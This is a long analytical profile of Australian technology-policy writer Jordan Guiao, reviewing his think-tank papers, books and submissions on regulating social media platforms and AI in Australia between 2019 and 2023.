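# Jordan Guiao: career, publications and views on technology and AI policy

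## From broadcasting to technology policy, up to 2020

Jordan Guiao is an Australian digital strategist who writes about regulating social media platforms and, more recently, artificial intelligence. Crikey, an Australian news site, lists him as director of responsible technology at the Centre of the Public Square, part of the Melbourne think tank Per Capita. Before he proposed rules for platforms, he ran social media for broadcasters, whose newsrooms relied on Facebook and similar services to reach part of their audience. That experience is the main reason to read him alongside the lawyers and economists who dominate the subject, although his early papers draw on it less than readers might expect.

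### What the profiles state

Nearly all the public information about Guiao's working life before 2019 is in short profiles that introduce him as an author or speaker. The earliest dated profile is the author note to his discussion paper *Distorting the public square* (November 2019). It lists him as a former head of social media at both of Australia's national public broadcasters, the Australian Broadcasting Corporation (ABC) and the Special Broadcasting Service (SBS), who had recently lived and worked in Silicon Valley.

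Four later or undated profiles cover the same material. His staff page at the Australia Institute, the Canberra think tank where he worked until late 2023, dates the Silicon Valley period to 2018/19 and mentions work for "financial industries". Melbourne University Publishing (MUP) and Monash University Publishing, which have both published his books, have author pages for him. SXSW Sydney, a technology and culture festival, published a speaker profile for a session on Wednesday 18 October, which places it in 2023.

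| Page | Role stated | Years of experience | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guiao, author note | Former head of social media at the ABC and SBS | Not given | November 2019 |
| Australia Institute, staff page | Former head of social media at the ABC and SBS | 14 | Undated |
| MUP, author page | Former head of social media at the ABC and SBS | Not given | Undated |
| Monash University Publishing, author page | Former digital strategist at the ABC; former head of social media at SBS | Not given | Undated |
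| SXSW Sydney, speaker page | Technology leader, with experience at the ABC, SBS and Network Ten | Over 15 | October 2023 |

Three of the five profiles describe him as head of social media at both public broadcasters, but they probably derive from one text, so they are poor corroboration for one another. Two come from the Australia Institute, and the MUP page repeats phrases from the institute's staff page, including a description of Silicon Valley as the "technology capital of the world". Monash University Publishing's version does not necessarily contradict them, since he could have held two jobs at one broadcaster, but it leaves his seniority at the ABC unclear. Only the festival profile mentions Network Ten, a commercial television network, and it gives no job title.

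None of the five gives a start or end date for any broadcasting job, names the financial firms, or identifies an employer in Silicon Valley. No broadcaster's announcement or trade press report appears to supply these details. It is safe to say that he held a senior social media role at SBS and worked on digital or social media strategy at the ABC, both before November 2019.

### The Centre for Responsible Technology

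The Australia Institute is a think tank that has researched public policy since 1994, mostly on economics, climate and social issues, and publishes its work to influence governments, journalists and voters. According to the Centre for Responsible Technology, the institute's technology policy initiative, the institute is funded by philanthropic trusts, individual donors, grants, and commissioned research for businesses, unions and non-government organisations. It refuses donations and commissions from political parties. It does not disclose its funding sources in detail, so outsiders cannot easily check whether a funder had a stake in a given report. Commentators often call the institute progressive or left-leaning, and critics point to senior staff who once worked for the Australian Greens, but it denies any formal political tie.

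It launched the Centre on 20 November 2019 with a public discussion in a bar at the Australian National University, which survives as a podcast episode, the Australia Institute's *The People vs Tech* (2019). In its launch statement the Australia Institute named four areas for the first phase of work:

- helping parents to raise "healthy digital kids"
- responsible data frameworks for organisations
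- the impact of AI on Australian jobs
- "rebuilding the public square", meaning the shared space in which citizens get news and argue about politics

AI was on the agenda three years before ChatGPT, but as a question about employment. Guiao started with the fourth area. The Centre's broader purpose, according to the Australia Institute's *Centre for Responsible Technology* page, was to give people "agency and influence" over technological change, partly by pressing governments and companies to correct the imbalance of knowledge between technology firms and the public. The page is now labelled "defunct".

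Peter Lewis led the Centre from the start while remaining a director of Essential Media, a research and campaign company. The Australia Institute introduced him as a social researcher and political campaign strategist. At the launch, he complained that governments had let digital disruption run unregulated on the assumption that technological change is good in itself, and that people working on the problem had nowhere to meet that was free of commercial interests.

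The Centre's director was also a director of Essential. Essential runs a regular opinion poll, which the Centre's first report relied on. Guiao's method note explains the poll's sampling and weighting but does not mention the director's role at Essential. Readers should know about it because the same person led the organisation asking for regulation and helped run the firm measuring support for it, though this is no reason to think the numbers are wrong.

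Guiao was with the Centre almost from its first day. The title page of his November 2019 paper and the Australia Institute's media release for it, *Public Supports Tighter Social Media Controls over Elections*, both give his position as adjunct fellow, a title that usually means a looser attachment than a staff post. His exact starting date is not public, but he must have begun work earlier that month at the latest, because a wire story about the findings, The New Daily's *Poll* (2019), appeared on 24 November, four days after the launch. By February 2021 he was a research fellow, according to the cover of his *Our attention for sale* (2021). Between the two papers he also wrote *Tech-xit*, a report on Australia's dependence on Google and Facebook.

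### The Digital Platforms Inquiry

The Centre opened about four months after the government released a long official study of the companies it wanted to regulate. On 4 December 2017 the treasurer, Scott Morrison, ordered the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC), which enforces competition and consumer law, to hold a public inquiry into search engines, social media platforms and services that aggregate other people's content. The terms of reference, reproduced in Australian Competition Law's *Digital Platforms Inquiry 2019*, cover these services' effect on competition in media and advertising. The Australian Treasury's *Response to Digital Platforms Inquiry* (2019) explains that the order was part of a wider package of changes to media law.

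The inquiry concentrated on Google and Facebook and concluded that both had market power, which is roughly the ability to set terms that customers must accept because they have no real alternative. In a later speech, *Data revolution consumer welfare and growth in the digital economy*, the ACCC called the two companies "essentially the gatekeepers" between businesses and Australian consumers. About 19.2 million Australians used Google Search each month and 17.3 million used Facebook, in a country of some 25 million people. An advertiser who wanted to reach most of the population had to deal with one company or the other, and each visit gave the companies more data to help them sell advertisements.

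The final report made recommendations on competition, consumer protection, privacy and media policy, according to a summary in Australian Competition Law's *Digital Platforms Inquiry*. In the ACCC's *Holistic dynamic reforms needed to address dominance of digital platforms*, its chair, Rod Sims, said that the companies' answer to the problems amounted to "trust us", and that the issues were too important to leave to them. The Australian Government released the report on 26 July 2019, accepted that reform was necessary, and took more than 100 written submissions over a 12-week consultation. Flew, Gillett and colleagues later used the inquiry in *Return of the regulatory state* to study how different kinds of public input affect platform regulation.

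The ACCC's material gave the new policy centre, which had few staff, a large supply of official evidence. Guiao used its figures on how many Australians used social media and got news there, and its chart of which rules applied to each kind of media. But because the ACCC had asked about competition and Guiao was making an argument about elections, he also needed other kinds of evidence.

### Two papers in 2019

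*Distorting the public square* is about political advertising on social media in the Australian federal election of May 2019. It starts from the unequal regulation of different media. Television, radio, newspapers and telecommunications each had their own rules, while social media performed some of the functions of all of them but was exempt from most of the obligations. Guiao's clearest example is the election blackout, which bans political advertising by broadcasters alone from the Wednesday before polling day, to give voters time to reflect. A party could therefore run a misleading advertisement on Facebook until election day, while television stations could not carry a reply. Guiao also reported that broadcasters thought the blackout outdated, and that some got around it by running political advertisements on their own streaming services. This weakens the example a little, because abolishing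 the blackout would remove the inequality as easily as extending it.

The paper then discusses micro-targeting, in which an advertiser combines personal data to pick out a narrow group of users and sends them a tailored message. Guiao's main example is Cambridge Analytica, the data firm that took information from 87 million Facebook profiles for political use. About 310,000 of those profiles belonged to Australians, but only 53 people in Australia had used the quiz app that collected the data. The app collected the others' data through their connections to other users, so individual consent could not have protected them. Micro-targeting is harder to police when advertisers combine it with "dark" advertisements, which appear only to the people they target. Journalists and rival candidates outside the target group do not see the claims, so they cannot correct them.

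Most of the evidence comes from press reports of the 2019 campaign, and the cases bear on different remedies:

- A Facebook page called Energy in Australia ran advertisements in favour of coal. A former Queensland MP had authorised it, and *The Guardian* later linked it to a campaign funded by the mining company Glencore. The electoral commission could not act, because the page complied with Facebook's rules.
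- The Liberal Party aimed advertisements at fans of popular car brands, falsely claiming that Labor would introduce a "car tax". These broadly complied with Facebook's advertising standards.
- A false claim that Labor planned a "death tax" spread widely. Labor complained repeatedly and Facebook declined to remove it.

The paper cites the Essential poll of November 2019, which found majority support for four measures. Of the respondents, 73% wanted platforms to ensure that political advertisements were factual, 70% wanted them to confirm that political advertisers were registered locally, 66% wanted an end to political micro-targeting, and 60% favoured a complete ban on political advertising on social media. Opposition ran from 6% to 13%, and between a fifth and a quarter of respondents took no position. Majorities of Coalition, Labor and Greens voters backed every measure. However, the question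 began with a reminder of elections in which social media advertising had contained inaccurate claims, and it included no opposing argument. The poll is therefore good evidence that regulation would not have been unpopular, but weaker evidence that voters had settled on these four measures.

The measures also look uneven when applied to these campaigns. Local registration would probably not have exposed the Glencore campaign, since the page already had a local politician's name on it. A rule requiring pages to disclose their funders would have been more likely to do so. A ban on paid advertising would have stopped the car tax advertisements but not the unpaid sharing of the death tax claim. The requirement for factual advertising raises the hardest question. Australian law let politicians lie in their advertisements, except in South Australia, which penalises misleading election advertising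 in state campaigns, so platforms would have had to enforce a standard that Parliament had not imposed on its own members. Guiao was aware of this and cited earlier Australia Institute research on truth-in-advertising laws, including a New Zealand model in which an industry body decides complaints, but he did not choose between the models or say who should rule on disputed claims.

The paper also does not show that false advertising changed the election result. Guiao cited figures showing that voters watched the Liberals' Facebook videos three times as much as Labor's, and a Labor review that blamed the party's own weak digital campaigning. A better-run campaign could explain much of the Liberals' advantage online. Accountability is a stronger basis for his case for regulation. Voters and rivals could not see who was saying what to whom, and Facebook had little reason to change that because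 it made money by giving advertisers data and reach. Guiao did not draw on his own years in broadcasting, where he would have seen Facebook's dependence on advertisers from the other side.

The government responded to the ACCC on 12 December 2019. The law firm HSF Kramer's summary, *We size up the government's stance on digital platforms regulation* (2019), lists A$26.9 million for a new digital platforms branch at the ACCC, an inquiry into online advertising, and plans for codes of conduct on disinformation, on privacy, and on bargaining between platforms and news businesses. Guiao replied the same month in a briefing note, *Disinformation is the real winner in government’s light touch response*. He called disinformation the most urgent issue and objected that the government wanted only a voluntary code, when Facebook's voluntary efforts had already failed. Lewis went further in the Australia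 Institute's *Digital Platforms Response Business as Usual for Big Tech*, complaining that hardly any ACCC proposal had survived unchanged and that the companies had escaped limits on buying their competitors.

The criticism was fair on disinformation, since a voluntary code came close to the "trust us" approach that Sims had rejected five months earlier. "Light touch" is a less accurate description of the rest of the response. The proposed bargaining code became the news media bargaining code, which was designed to make large platforms negotiate payment with publishers, and Facebook objected so strongly that it blocked news for Australian users in 2021. The Centre also took much of its agenda from the response. The industry group DIGI was consulting on a disinformation code by November 2020, when the Centre made a submission, according to the Australia Institute's research list. The advertising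 inquiry prompted Guiao's *Our attention for sale* three months later.

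## Reports and books on social media platforms, 2020 to 2022

In 2019 Guiao wanted Parliament to regulate Facebook, and from October 2020 he also wanted Australia to build a public alternative to it. He added the second proposal because Facebook and Google had threatened to cut services in response to the planned news media bargaining code.

### Tech-xit and the threat to leave

The ACCC published a draft of the code in mid-2020. An article in The Conversation explained that it would require Facebook and Google to negotiate licence payments with Australian news businesses, share data about the people reading their news, and warn them of changes to the algorithms that rank it. Facebook's managing director for Australia and New Zealand, Will Easton, replied that if the draft became law, the company would stop Australians from sharing any news on Facebook and Instagram. According to TechNewsWorld's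 *Aussies Mull State-Run Alternative to Facebook, Google*, Easton argued that the ACCC had misjudged who gained from news on Facebook, because news was a small part of what users saw and earned the company little, while publishers got a large audience. Google made a bigger threat in January 2021, when its Australian managing director, Mel Silva, told senators that the company would have "no real choice" but to withdraw Google Search, as Cotton (2021) reported in *Imagine life without Google*.

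Between the two threats, Guiao wrote *Tech-xit* (2020), an Australia Institute discussion paper on what Australia would lose if the companies withdrew. He rated each kind of withdrawal by how likely it was and how much damage it would do. McIntyre's *What happens next if Facebook, Google pull from Australia?* (2020) summarised the ratings for the advertising industry.

| Withdrawal | Likelihood | Expected effect |
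|---|---|---|
| Google ends or limits Google News | Likely | Some disruption, after which the market settles |
| Facebook removes news | Likely | "Very significant", with misinformation filling the gap |
| Either company withdraws its advertising services | Unlikely | Significant risks for local businesses |
| Google withdraws all its products | Highly unlikely | Disruption to health and education services |

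Guiao was more worried about Facebook removing news than about Google doing so, because almost a third of Australians used Facebook as their main source of news. He also thought Facebook was more likely than Google to leave the country, since it had recently threatened to leave Ireland. A complete exit by either company was improbable because, as McIntyre pointed out, together they took 81% of Australian spending on digital advertising, or about A$8 billion a year.

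The recommendations went well beyond news. Guiao wanted the government to speed up the ACCC's proposals on privacy and consumer protection, audit its own reliance on the large platforms, and limit the number of government contracts any one technology supplier could hold. These measures suited the risks he had identified, and the audit would have been useful even if no platform left Australia.

His other main proposal, a publicly owned social network run by the ABC, attracted most of the attention. It would not track its users or sell their data. Users would have profiles, publish their own material, form groups, chat and comment. The ABC already had a national audience and some experience of gathering contributions from the public, for example through Triple J Unearthed, where unsigned musicians post their songs. But the proposal addressed only the risk from Facebook, and would not help a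 school that had lost its Google software.

### The case against an ABC network

A contributor to The Conversation made the most detailed criticism, calling the idea worthy but "an impossible ask in the current political climate". The ABC had just cut A$84 million from its budget and lost more than 200 staff, and the government denied cutting its funding. By comparison, Twitter had raised roughly US$1.5 billion from investors and Reddit roughly US$550 million.

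The ABC had also tried parts of this before and dropped them, largely because of the cost of moderating users' posts. It had ended comments on news stories, closed the forums of the current affairs program Four Corners, and in 2019 shut ABC Open, its site for stories by people in regional Australia. To run a full network, the ABC would have to find and remove illegal content at a scale that commercial platforms still could not manage, and it would lack their machine learning expertise and contract moderators.

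American critics doubted that anyone would use it. Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, told TechNewsWorld that the idea lacked "any real feasibility" and that a government removing posts would be engaging in censorship. Dan Kennedy, a journalism professor, pointed to several failed attempts to replace Facebook, all of which had struggled because people stay where their friends are. Nick Charles of the Save Journalism Project suggested instead forcing social networks to connect with one another, as telephone companies must.

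The censorship objection is weaker than the others because the ABC is independent of the government and already makes editorial decisions under published policies. The objections about money, moderation and uptake are serious, and Guiao had to answer them in the next paper.

### The news block of February 2021

Facebook carried out its threat in February 2021, before that paper appeared, by blocking Australian news. The block also removed hundreds of pages unrelated to the code, including those of the Bureau of Meteorology and Fire and Rescue NSW. Facebook restored them after about a week, once the government had agreed to amendments. The amended law required the treasurer to consider any deals a platform had already made with publishers before applying the code to it.

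Parliament passed the code with support from both major parties. Lewis (2022) told a parliamentary committee that the code had improved the finances of Australian news media, and that it was the only one of the ACCC's 23 recommendations to have passed Parliament. But the amendment left Facebook free to choose its partners. Facebook refused deals with SBS and The Conversation, and the Centre for Responsible Technology called on the government to bring the company formally under the code. The problem returned in 2024, when Reset Tech Australia (2024) described a "stand-off with Meta", Facebook's parent company, over the same law.

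*Tech-xit* correctly rated a Facebook news ban as likely, but the block was too short to test its prediction that misinformation would take over. The block also showed that public agencies had relied too much on one company's pages. It is less clear whether the block supported the case for a new social network, because the ABC News app became the most downloaded app in Australia during that time, so people who wanted news found a way to get it directly from a publisher.

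### The Public Square Project

Guiao and Lewis set out the ABC proposal at length in *The Public Square Project* in April 2021. They start with Facebook's advertising business, which depends on people staying on the site and revealing as much as possible about themselves. The company's algorithms therefore favour posts that get a reaction, and angry posts do so more reliably than accurate or polite ones. On this account, better moderation cannot fix the problem, because the ranking that causes it also produces the revenue.

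The mechanism is plausible, but the paper's evidence is thin, mostly magazine and newspaper articles. For "filter bubbles", the idea that algorithms isolate people among opinions they already hold, it cites a Reuters Institute article subtitled "Bursting some myths", which should have suggested more caution.

Their model for an alternative is early radio. In the 1920s and 1930s, governments in the Soviet Union and Germany used radio for propaganda, while in the United States private owners gave airtime to antisemitic broadcasters. John Reith, the BBC's first director-general, developed a third kind of service, publicly funded but independent of the state. Guiao and Lewis see the same choice today between American commercial platforms and Chinese state control, and they adopt the media scholar Ethan Zuckerman's argument that no business model is inevitable. The comparison leaves out the BBC's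 initial monopoly on British broadcasting, whereas an ABC network would have had to compete with a service that 16 million Australians used every day.

The proposed platform has three "pillars":

- **Communities around existing content.** Users would comment on ABC programs and articles, and share them, through a single verified profile, on the ABC's own sites instead of on Facebook.
- **Content made by communities.** People interested in gardening, sport, faith or local music would publish their own work, with ABC staff to encourage them, as ABC Open had done.
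- **Community input into government.** Surveys, online town halls and citizens' juries would collect opinions on policy and pass them to governments.

Algorithms would recommend a range of credible material, and the public could inspect how they worked. The design would also slow people down before they shared something. Later, a regulator could accredit other publishers to use the network, and the ABC would become one of several content suppliers. Information Age reported that Lewis said at the launch that the ABC had to come first because nobody could build an audience from nothing.

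The polling offers less support than the summary suggests. Guiao and Lewis report that 57% of Australians think Facebook has too much power. But respondents were asked whether the largest platforms "have too much power and should be broken up", so the figure combines two opinions, and the paper does not argue for the second. The poll also found that 61% would like better alternatives to platforms like Facebook. That is easy to agree with, and it does not show how many would use a network run by the ABC or pay taxes for it.

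### Does the paper answer its critics?

Guiao and Lewis suggest that money for the network could come from larger grants to the ABC, national security funds, a tax on digital advertising, and savings on the consultations that governments already pay for. They don't estimate what the network would cost to build or run, so a reader cannot judge whether these sources would be enough. Their proposal that vendors could pay for access to particular communities of interest also conflicts with the purpose of the project, because it is a milder version of Facebook's business.

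Some of the technical claims are optimistic too. One is that the ABC could easily switch on comments. Another is that products such as Sprout Social and Hootsuite could host the network's content, although these two are mainly tools for managing posts on other companies' networks.

They are more candid about moderation. They accept that policing millions of profiles by hand would be "prohibitively labour intensive", and they note that ABC Open alone had more than 50 producers. They propose combining paid community managers with volunteers, as Reddit does, and letting users vote comments up or down. This might work for a gardening group, but it is a much poorer answer for illegal material, which an organisation cannot safely leave to volunteers, and for election arguments, where votes reward the larger side. At the launch, Lizzie O'Shea, the chair of Digital Rights Watch, said the network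 should reward moderators with money or status because their work was essential. That is fair to the moderators, but paying them would add to the cost.

The paper's international examples also support the case for a smaller project. Front Porch Forum, in the American state of Vermont, is a carefully moderated local email list. Taiwan's Join is a government consultation site with more than four million participants. France's Tchap is a messaging app for officials. All three succeeded with narrower aims than replacing Facebook, while several national networks that competed with it, such as South Korea's Cyworld, declined. If the ABC had reopened its comment sections, revived ABC Open and run regular online consultations, it would have delivered a good part of all three pillars at a cost it could estimate in advance. Guiao and Lewis come close to proposing this when they suggest the government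 pillar could begin with surveys and polls.

This paper draws on Guiao's years in broadcasting more than his earlier work did. He and Lewis criticise the ABC's marketing team for spending public money on Facebook advertising and for leaving its audience's conversations on Facebook, which they call a "fundamental failure in strategic thinking". They also expect resistance from staff who would prefer to hire journalists. Guiao knew the practice from his time at the ABC, although the paper does not mention his part in it.

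He repeated the argument for an American audience in May 2021, after the Oversight Board, a body that Facebook set up to review its moderation decisions, ruled on the company's suspension of Donald Trump. In *Facebook Oversight Board's haphazard ruling validates need for public social media alternative*, Guiao (2021) took the indecisive ruling as a sign that a company could not act as a court for public debate.

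In November 2021 Melbourne University Publishing released the Australia Institute's *The Public Square Project: Reimagining Our Digital Future*, a book of essays that he and Lewis had edited. It covers how to pay for public-interest media, how to build a civic platform that values facts and civility, and how to use personal data for the common good. The contributors include Mark Andrejevic, who had proposed a public social network in 2013, and Eli Pariser, who coined "filter bubble". Venessa Paech, the director of a body for online community managers, and Dan Stinton, the managing director of Guardian Australia, had practical knowledge that the April paper needed. Bronwyn Carlson and Megan Williams, scholars of Indigenous studies and health, also wrote for the book.

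By the end of the year the Centre was describing the idea more modestly, proposing in a newspaper column "a civic platform – as opposed to a social media platform" that would use the ABC's reach and the public's trust in it. That description fits the three pillars better and avoids a comparison with Facebook that the ABC was bound to lose.

### Home quarantine, influencers and competition

The Centre also worked on more immediate problems. In September 2021 it opposed the use of facial recognition to enforce home quarantine during the Covid-19 pandemic. The apps asked people at intervals to prove who and where they were, by matching their face and their phone's location. The Australia Institute's *Government's forced rollout of facial recognition for home quarantine needs strict limits* warned of errors in identifying women and people of colour, and of later uses that nobody had agreed to.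 If governments went ahead anyway, the Centre wanted four minimum protections:

- use for quarantine only, with consent, an expiry date for images, and "one-to-one" checks that compare a face with one stored record instead of searching a database
- state privacy laws that treat biometric data as sensitive, as federal law does
- human rights protections against misuse
- an expert group to advise on AI ethics

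The worry about later uses had some basis, because police in several states had already used data from Covid check-in apps for ordinary investigations. Western Australia's government replied that it had banned this, and its police said that 97,000 people had gone through home quarantine with facial recognition without incident, according to Gadgets 360 (2021). The ban meets part of the Centre's concern, but the police figure does not show how often the software failed to recognise someone. The Human Rights Law Centre and Digital Rights Watch wrote to health ministers with similar demands (Human Rights Law Centre, *Rights groups call for stronger privacy protections in home quarantine apps*, 2021).

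In his 2021 report on influencers, *Insta-harms make Insta-money*, Guiao again criticised the unequal rules for different media, as he had in 2019. Influencers could charge up to A$20,000 for a post, but only two self-regulating codes covered them. SBS's *Influencers monetising 'misinformation' and 'shoddy advice', according to new report* described two of his cases: a parenting blogger who questioned Covid vaccines, and a former reality television contestant who sold nutrition advice without qualifications. He wanted influencers' advertising to follow the same rules as advertising in other media, and he asked the ACCC to reconsider its threshold for investigating cases. The ACCC declined to comment to SBS and referred it to the regulators of medicines and of financial services, which supports his complaint that influencers were not clearly any one agency's responsibility.

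In *No choice, no rules*, a September 2022 submission to the ACCC, Guiao argued that Facebook and YouTube had become necessities with no real substitutes. He recommended investigating Facebook and Google for breaches of competition law and investing in Australian alternatives. The ACCC later agreed in part, finding in its report on social media services that Meta still had significant market power despite TikTok's growth, according to iTnews' *Despite the popularity of TikTok, Meta still has the market power*.

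His proposal on influencers is harder to defend. In 2021 he had wanted the public to know when an influencer was unqualified. He now wanted to ban influencers from any content that requires qualifications, including health policy and "COVID/pandemic related topics". Selling a medical treatment should require expertise, but a ban worded this broadly could also cover criticism of a lockdown, which is ordinary political speech.

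### Disconnect

Guiao's reports had treated social media users mainly as consumers and voters. For his book *Disconnect* (Guiao, 2022), published that November by Monash University Publishing, he interviewed Covid "freedom fighters" who opposed lockdowns and vaccine mandates, believers in QAnon (a conspiracy theory about a secret ring of child abusers), people absorbed in their own image on social media, online gamers and men's rights activists. He asked how they had become so involved and how they had got out, and interpreted their answers using research on psychology, neuroscience and addiction. He donated his proceeds to the Australia Institute.

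Two of the four people who endorse the book on its publisher's page, Ed Santow and Fiona Martin, had contributed to the 2021 collection, so an outside review is more useful than their endorsements. Joshua Krook reviewed the book in Australian Book Review in May 2023 (*Online polarisation*) and retold several of its interviews. Stacey noticed that her friend Diana liked to share conspiracy theories. Diana's posts became more frequent and more bizarre, a progression Guiao considers typical of QAnon followers. Kylie lost her job and became homeless during the pandemic. She found comfort only in an online group opposed to lockdowns, then joined a protest convoy to Canberra.

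According to Guiao, people are most open to extreme groups when they are lonely or in trouble. The group gives them company, the platform shows them more of the same material, and believers adapt foreign stories to local events. Australian followers of QAnon, for instance, took its false story about trafficking tunnels in Hollywood and applied it to Melbourne's storm drains.

His remedies, as Krook summarises them, are mostly about technology. He looks to European regulation, including privacy law and the planned AI Act, and wants companies to build ethics into their products from the start. He also wants the public to stop treating technology founders as heroes and take time to reassess what technology is for.

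These remedies do not quite fit the interviews. Kylie's troubles began with unemployment and homelessness, and earlier help with either might have done more for her than a privacy law. Interviews with people who became absorbed cannot show how many others used the same platforms without harm, or how much the algorithms contributed. They are better evidence of what becoming absorbed is like and why ridicule is unlikely to bring anyone back.

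Krook liked the book's empathy and found it hard to put down. His main complaint was that Guiao "fails to grapple" with how far Australia had fallen behind other countries. He thought the book should have discussed the think tanks that take money from Microsoft and Google, and Australia's lack of comprehensive privacy law. The second point is a little overstated, since Australia has a federal Privacy Act, which the Centre had cited in its work on facial recognition. His main complaint may be right about the book, but Guiao had spent much of the previous three years writing about Australian regulation. *Tech-xit* and the submissions to the ACCC contain more of that argument.

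## Arguments about AI regulation at the Australia Institute, 2023

In *Disconnect*, Guiao had looked to Europe's planned AI Act as a model. Seven months later, on 1 June 2023, the Australian government asked the public what rules it should adopt. The industry minister, Ed Husic, released a discussion paper on "safe and responsible AI" and a scientific report on generative AI, which produces text, images or music on request. In *Safe and responsible AI*, Husic called the task "a balancing act" and pointed to A$41 million in the latest budget to help businesses develop and adopt AI responsibly.

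The paper listed 20 questions, which the law firm Cornwalls reprinted in *Mind the Gap*. They included whether to make transparency compulsory, whether to ban some uses completely, and whether rules should bind the developers of AI systems, the organisations that deploy them, or both. The Australian Government left intellectual property, effects on jobs and specifically military uses out of the paper's scope, but Guiao still wrote about copyright and weapons.

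His general position was common. According to the Australian Government's *Safe and Responsible AI in Australia Consultation, Interim Response* (2024), almost everyone who made a submission wanted the government to act, and there was broad agreement that voluntary commitments by companies were not enough.

### The July submission

In *No 'Responsible AI' without transparency and accountability* (2023), Guiao made five recommendations on behalf of the Centre for Responsible Technology. The first was that companies such as OpenAI, Google, Meta and Amazon should have to disclose what data they used to train their models and where they got it. Otherwise, he argued, regulators and the public could not tell whether creators had consented or whether the data was private. His examples included public posts, authors' work, and health and financial records that people assume are confidential.

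Disclosure was a sensible place to start, because an author cannot claim payment for a book without knowing that a company copied it. But Guiao did not specify how detailed the disclosure should be. If the rule were loosely worded, a company could comply by reporting that it had used "books and websites", which would not tell authors whether their own work was copied.

The submission also states incorrectly that Google had changed its terms so that it could train AI on any data its products captured. The news story Guiao cited was about data scraped from the public web. He made the narrower claim, that Google could use any public data, in *The AI wishes of govt will be lip service without accountability*, a column for the technology policy news site InnovationAus.

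Guiao wanted the Privacy Act, then under review, to cover AI explicitly. He argued that companies should obtain consent, collect only the minimum data necessary, and use it only for the purpose for which people provided it. To illustrate the last principle, he said Gmail users would not expect Google to train AI on their emails, though he gave no evidence that Google was doing so. The purpose rule is the most useful of the three for AI, since it would stop a company from turning old customer records into training data without asking. The minimum data necessary is much harder to define for a general-purpose model, which usually improves with more data.

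He also wanted companies to pay the owners of the material they trained on. OpenAI had used news sites, online forums and BookCorpus, a collection of unpublished book manuscripts, and authors were suing it. The company had also agreed to license stories from the Associated Press. Guiao welcomed such deals but wanted every owner of a large AI system to be required to pay, not only those that volunteered. Facebook made deals with only some Australian publishers, which supports his case for a requirement.

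However, payment would be more complicated than under the news media bargaining code, which involved a limited number of publishers. The claimants would include musicians, programmers and, because Guiao added "owners of any data", possibly everyone who had posted on a forum. He did not suggest how to divide the money. In July 2026 the prime minister supported the principle, saying that writers and artists "must retain ownership" of their work (University of Sydney, 2026).

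### Google and the National AI Centre

In the fourth recommendation, on funding for AI research, Guiao wanted independent oversight of public and non-profit bodies that took corporate money. He accepted that such money might be welcome, because governments could not necessarily match the spending of the largest technology companies. His main example was the National AI Centre, run by the national science agency, CSIRO. The centre trains businesses and promotes models of AI governance, and he described it as part of Google's Digital Future Initiative, a five-year, A$1 billion investment in Australia.

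That overstates the connection. Brookes reported in *Google made founding partner of CSIRO’s National AI Centre* that Google was the centre's first founding partner and would share skills with CSIRO. The government had allocated nearly A$45 million to the centre and a scholarship program. CSIRO's *Google Australia announces 1 billion Digital Future Initiative* (2021) describes a different partnership, to research subjects such as natural hazards and the Great Barrier Reef. Google's *One year of the Digital Future Initiative* also does not list the centre among its projects. A conflict of interest was still possible, since Google had a formal role in a body that advised businesses on using AI responsibly. Guiao could have added that the centre's director, Stela Solar, had previously led AI sales and strategy at Microsoft.

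To show what could go wrong, he cited Timnit Gebru, a former leader of Google's AI ethics team who had criticised large AI models in her research. Guiao wrote that Google had fired her, while Google said it had accepted her resignation. In the InnovationAus column, he also cited the case of her colleague Margaret Mitchell and asked whether academics and think tanks would criticise the companies that funded them, a fair question that also applies to the Australia Institute and its funders.

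### A moratorium on the worst uses

Finally, Guiao asked the government to draw up a register of AI risks and then impose a moratorium on the most harmful applications. He suggested three candidates:

- widespread political manipulation with deepfakes, which are realistic fabricated recordings or images
- social scoring systems that discriminate against particular groups
- automation of military systems and weapons

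Creating the register first makes sense because the government would have to define each use before stopping it. Those definitions would matter because "automation" could mean a weapon that selects its own targets or software that schedules aircraft repairs, and a careless ban on political deepfakes would also cover satire. Guiao gave no duration for the moratorium and no conditions for lifting it, so it is hard to tell how it would differ from a permanent ban. Social scoring is the easiest of the three to prohibit, and other submissions to the consultation also proposed banning it.

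### Who is responsible for "responsible AI"?

In October, Guiao objected to the phrase "responsible AI" in a second InnovationAus column, *Why ‘responsible AI’ has a fundamental flaw*. Responsibility belongs to someone in particular, but the phrase does not specify whether that is the company that developed a system, the organisation that deployed it, the person using it or an intermediary between them. Companies could therefore commit to responsible AI without accepting liability for anything.

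In a hypothetical case, a woman applies for a job at a hospital after two years away from work for cancer treatment. Software ranks her near the bottom because of the gap in her career, and nobody reads her application.

| Party | What it did | Its likely defence |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Trained a general-purpose language model | It did not design the model for hiring |
| Licensee, a software company | Used the model to build a tool that ranks applicants | It told customers to check the rankings |
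| Deploying organisation, the hospital | Bought the tool | It chose a supplier with published ethics principles |
| User, a recruiter | Read only the top 20 applications | The hospital allowed no time for the rest |

All four could sincerely support the principle that AI should be fair, but that principle does not establish who should have tested the tool on people with career gaps or who owes the applicant an explanation. She could probably bring a disability discrimination claim against the hospital. However, she would first have to find out that software had ranked her, and two companies she had never dealt with would hold the evidence of how it did so.

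A law could require the developer to disclose the model's known weaknesses, the software company to test the tool for use in hiring, and the hospital to tell applicants about the tool and keep records. Guiao developed his account of the problem more fully than his solution. He did not propose dividing duties this way in the column, and none of his five recommendations in July would have settled who should compensate the applicant.

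Guiao took part of the argument from the NSW Ombudsman (2023), an independent office that investigates complaints about public authorities in New South Wales. In its own submission, the office said that responsibility requires a person who bears it, someone they owe it to, something they are responsible for, and a standard to judge them by. It concluded that there is "no such thing as 'Responsible AI'", and noted that people speak of responsible lending by banks but never of responsible loans. It also warned against treating responsibility as a checklist that a system passes once, since an initially lawful system can cause harm after the law or the system's use changes.

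The NSW Ombudsman had dealt with a case in which Revenue NSW, a state agency, used an automated system to take unpaid fines from people's bank accounts, including those of people already in financial difficulty. To make such systems easier to oversee, the office suggested requiring agencies to obtain an independent audit and a legal certificate before using them. An investigator could then ask whether the agency had tested properly for bias, which is much easier to answer than whether an algorithm is biased. This proposal is more practical than anything in Guiao's column. The office also thought that regulation based on principles seemed appropriate if detailed guidance supported it, but Guiao did not mention this when he quoted the office's criticism of the phrase.

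Guiao then described how companies avoid binding rules. In "ethics washing", a company makes a show of ethics but carries on as before. In "ethics lobbying", it argues for self-regulation and emphasises existing laws over new ones. In "ethics shopping", it supports only the regulations that suit it.

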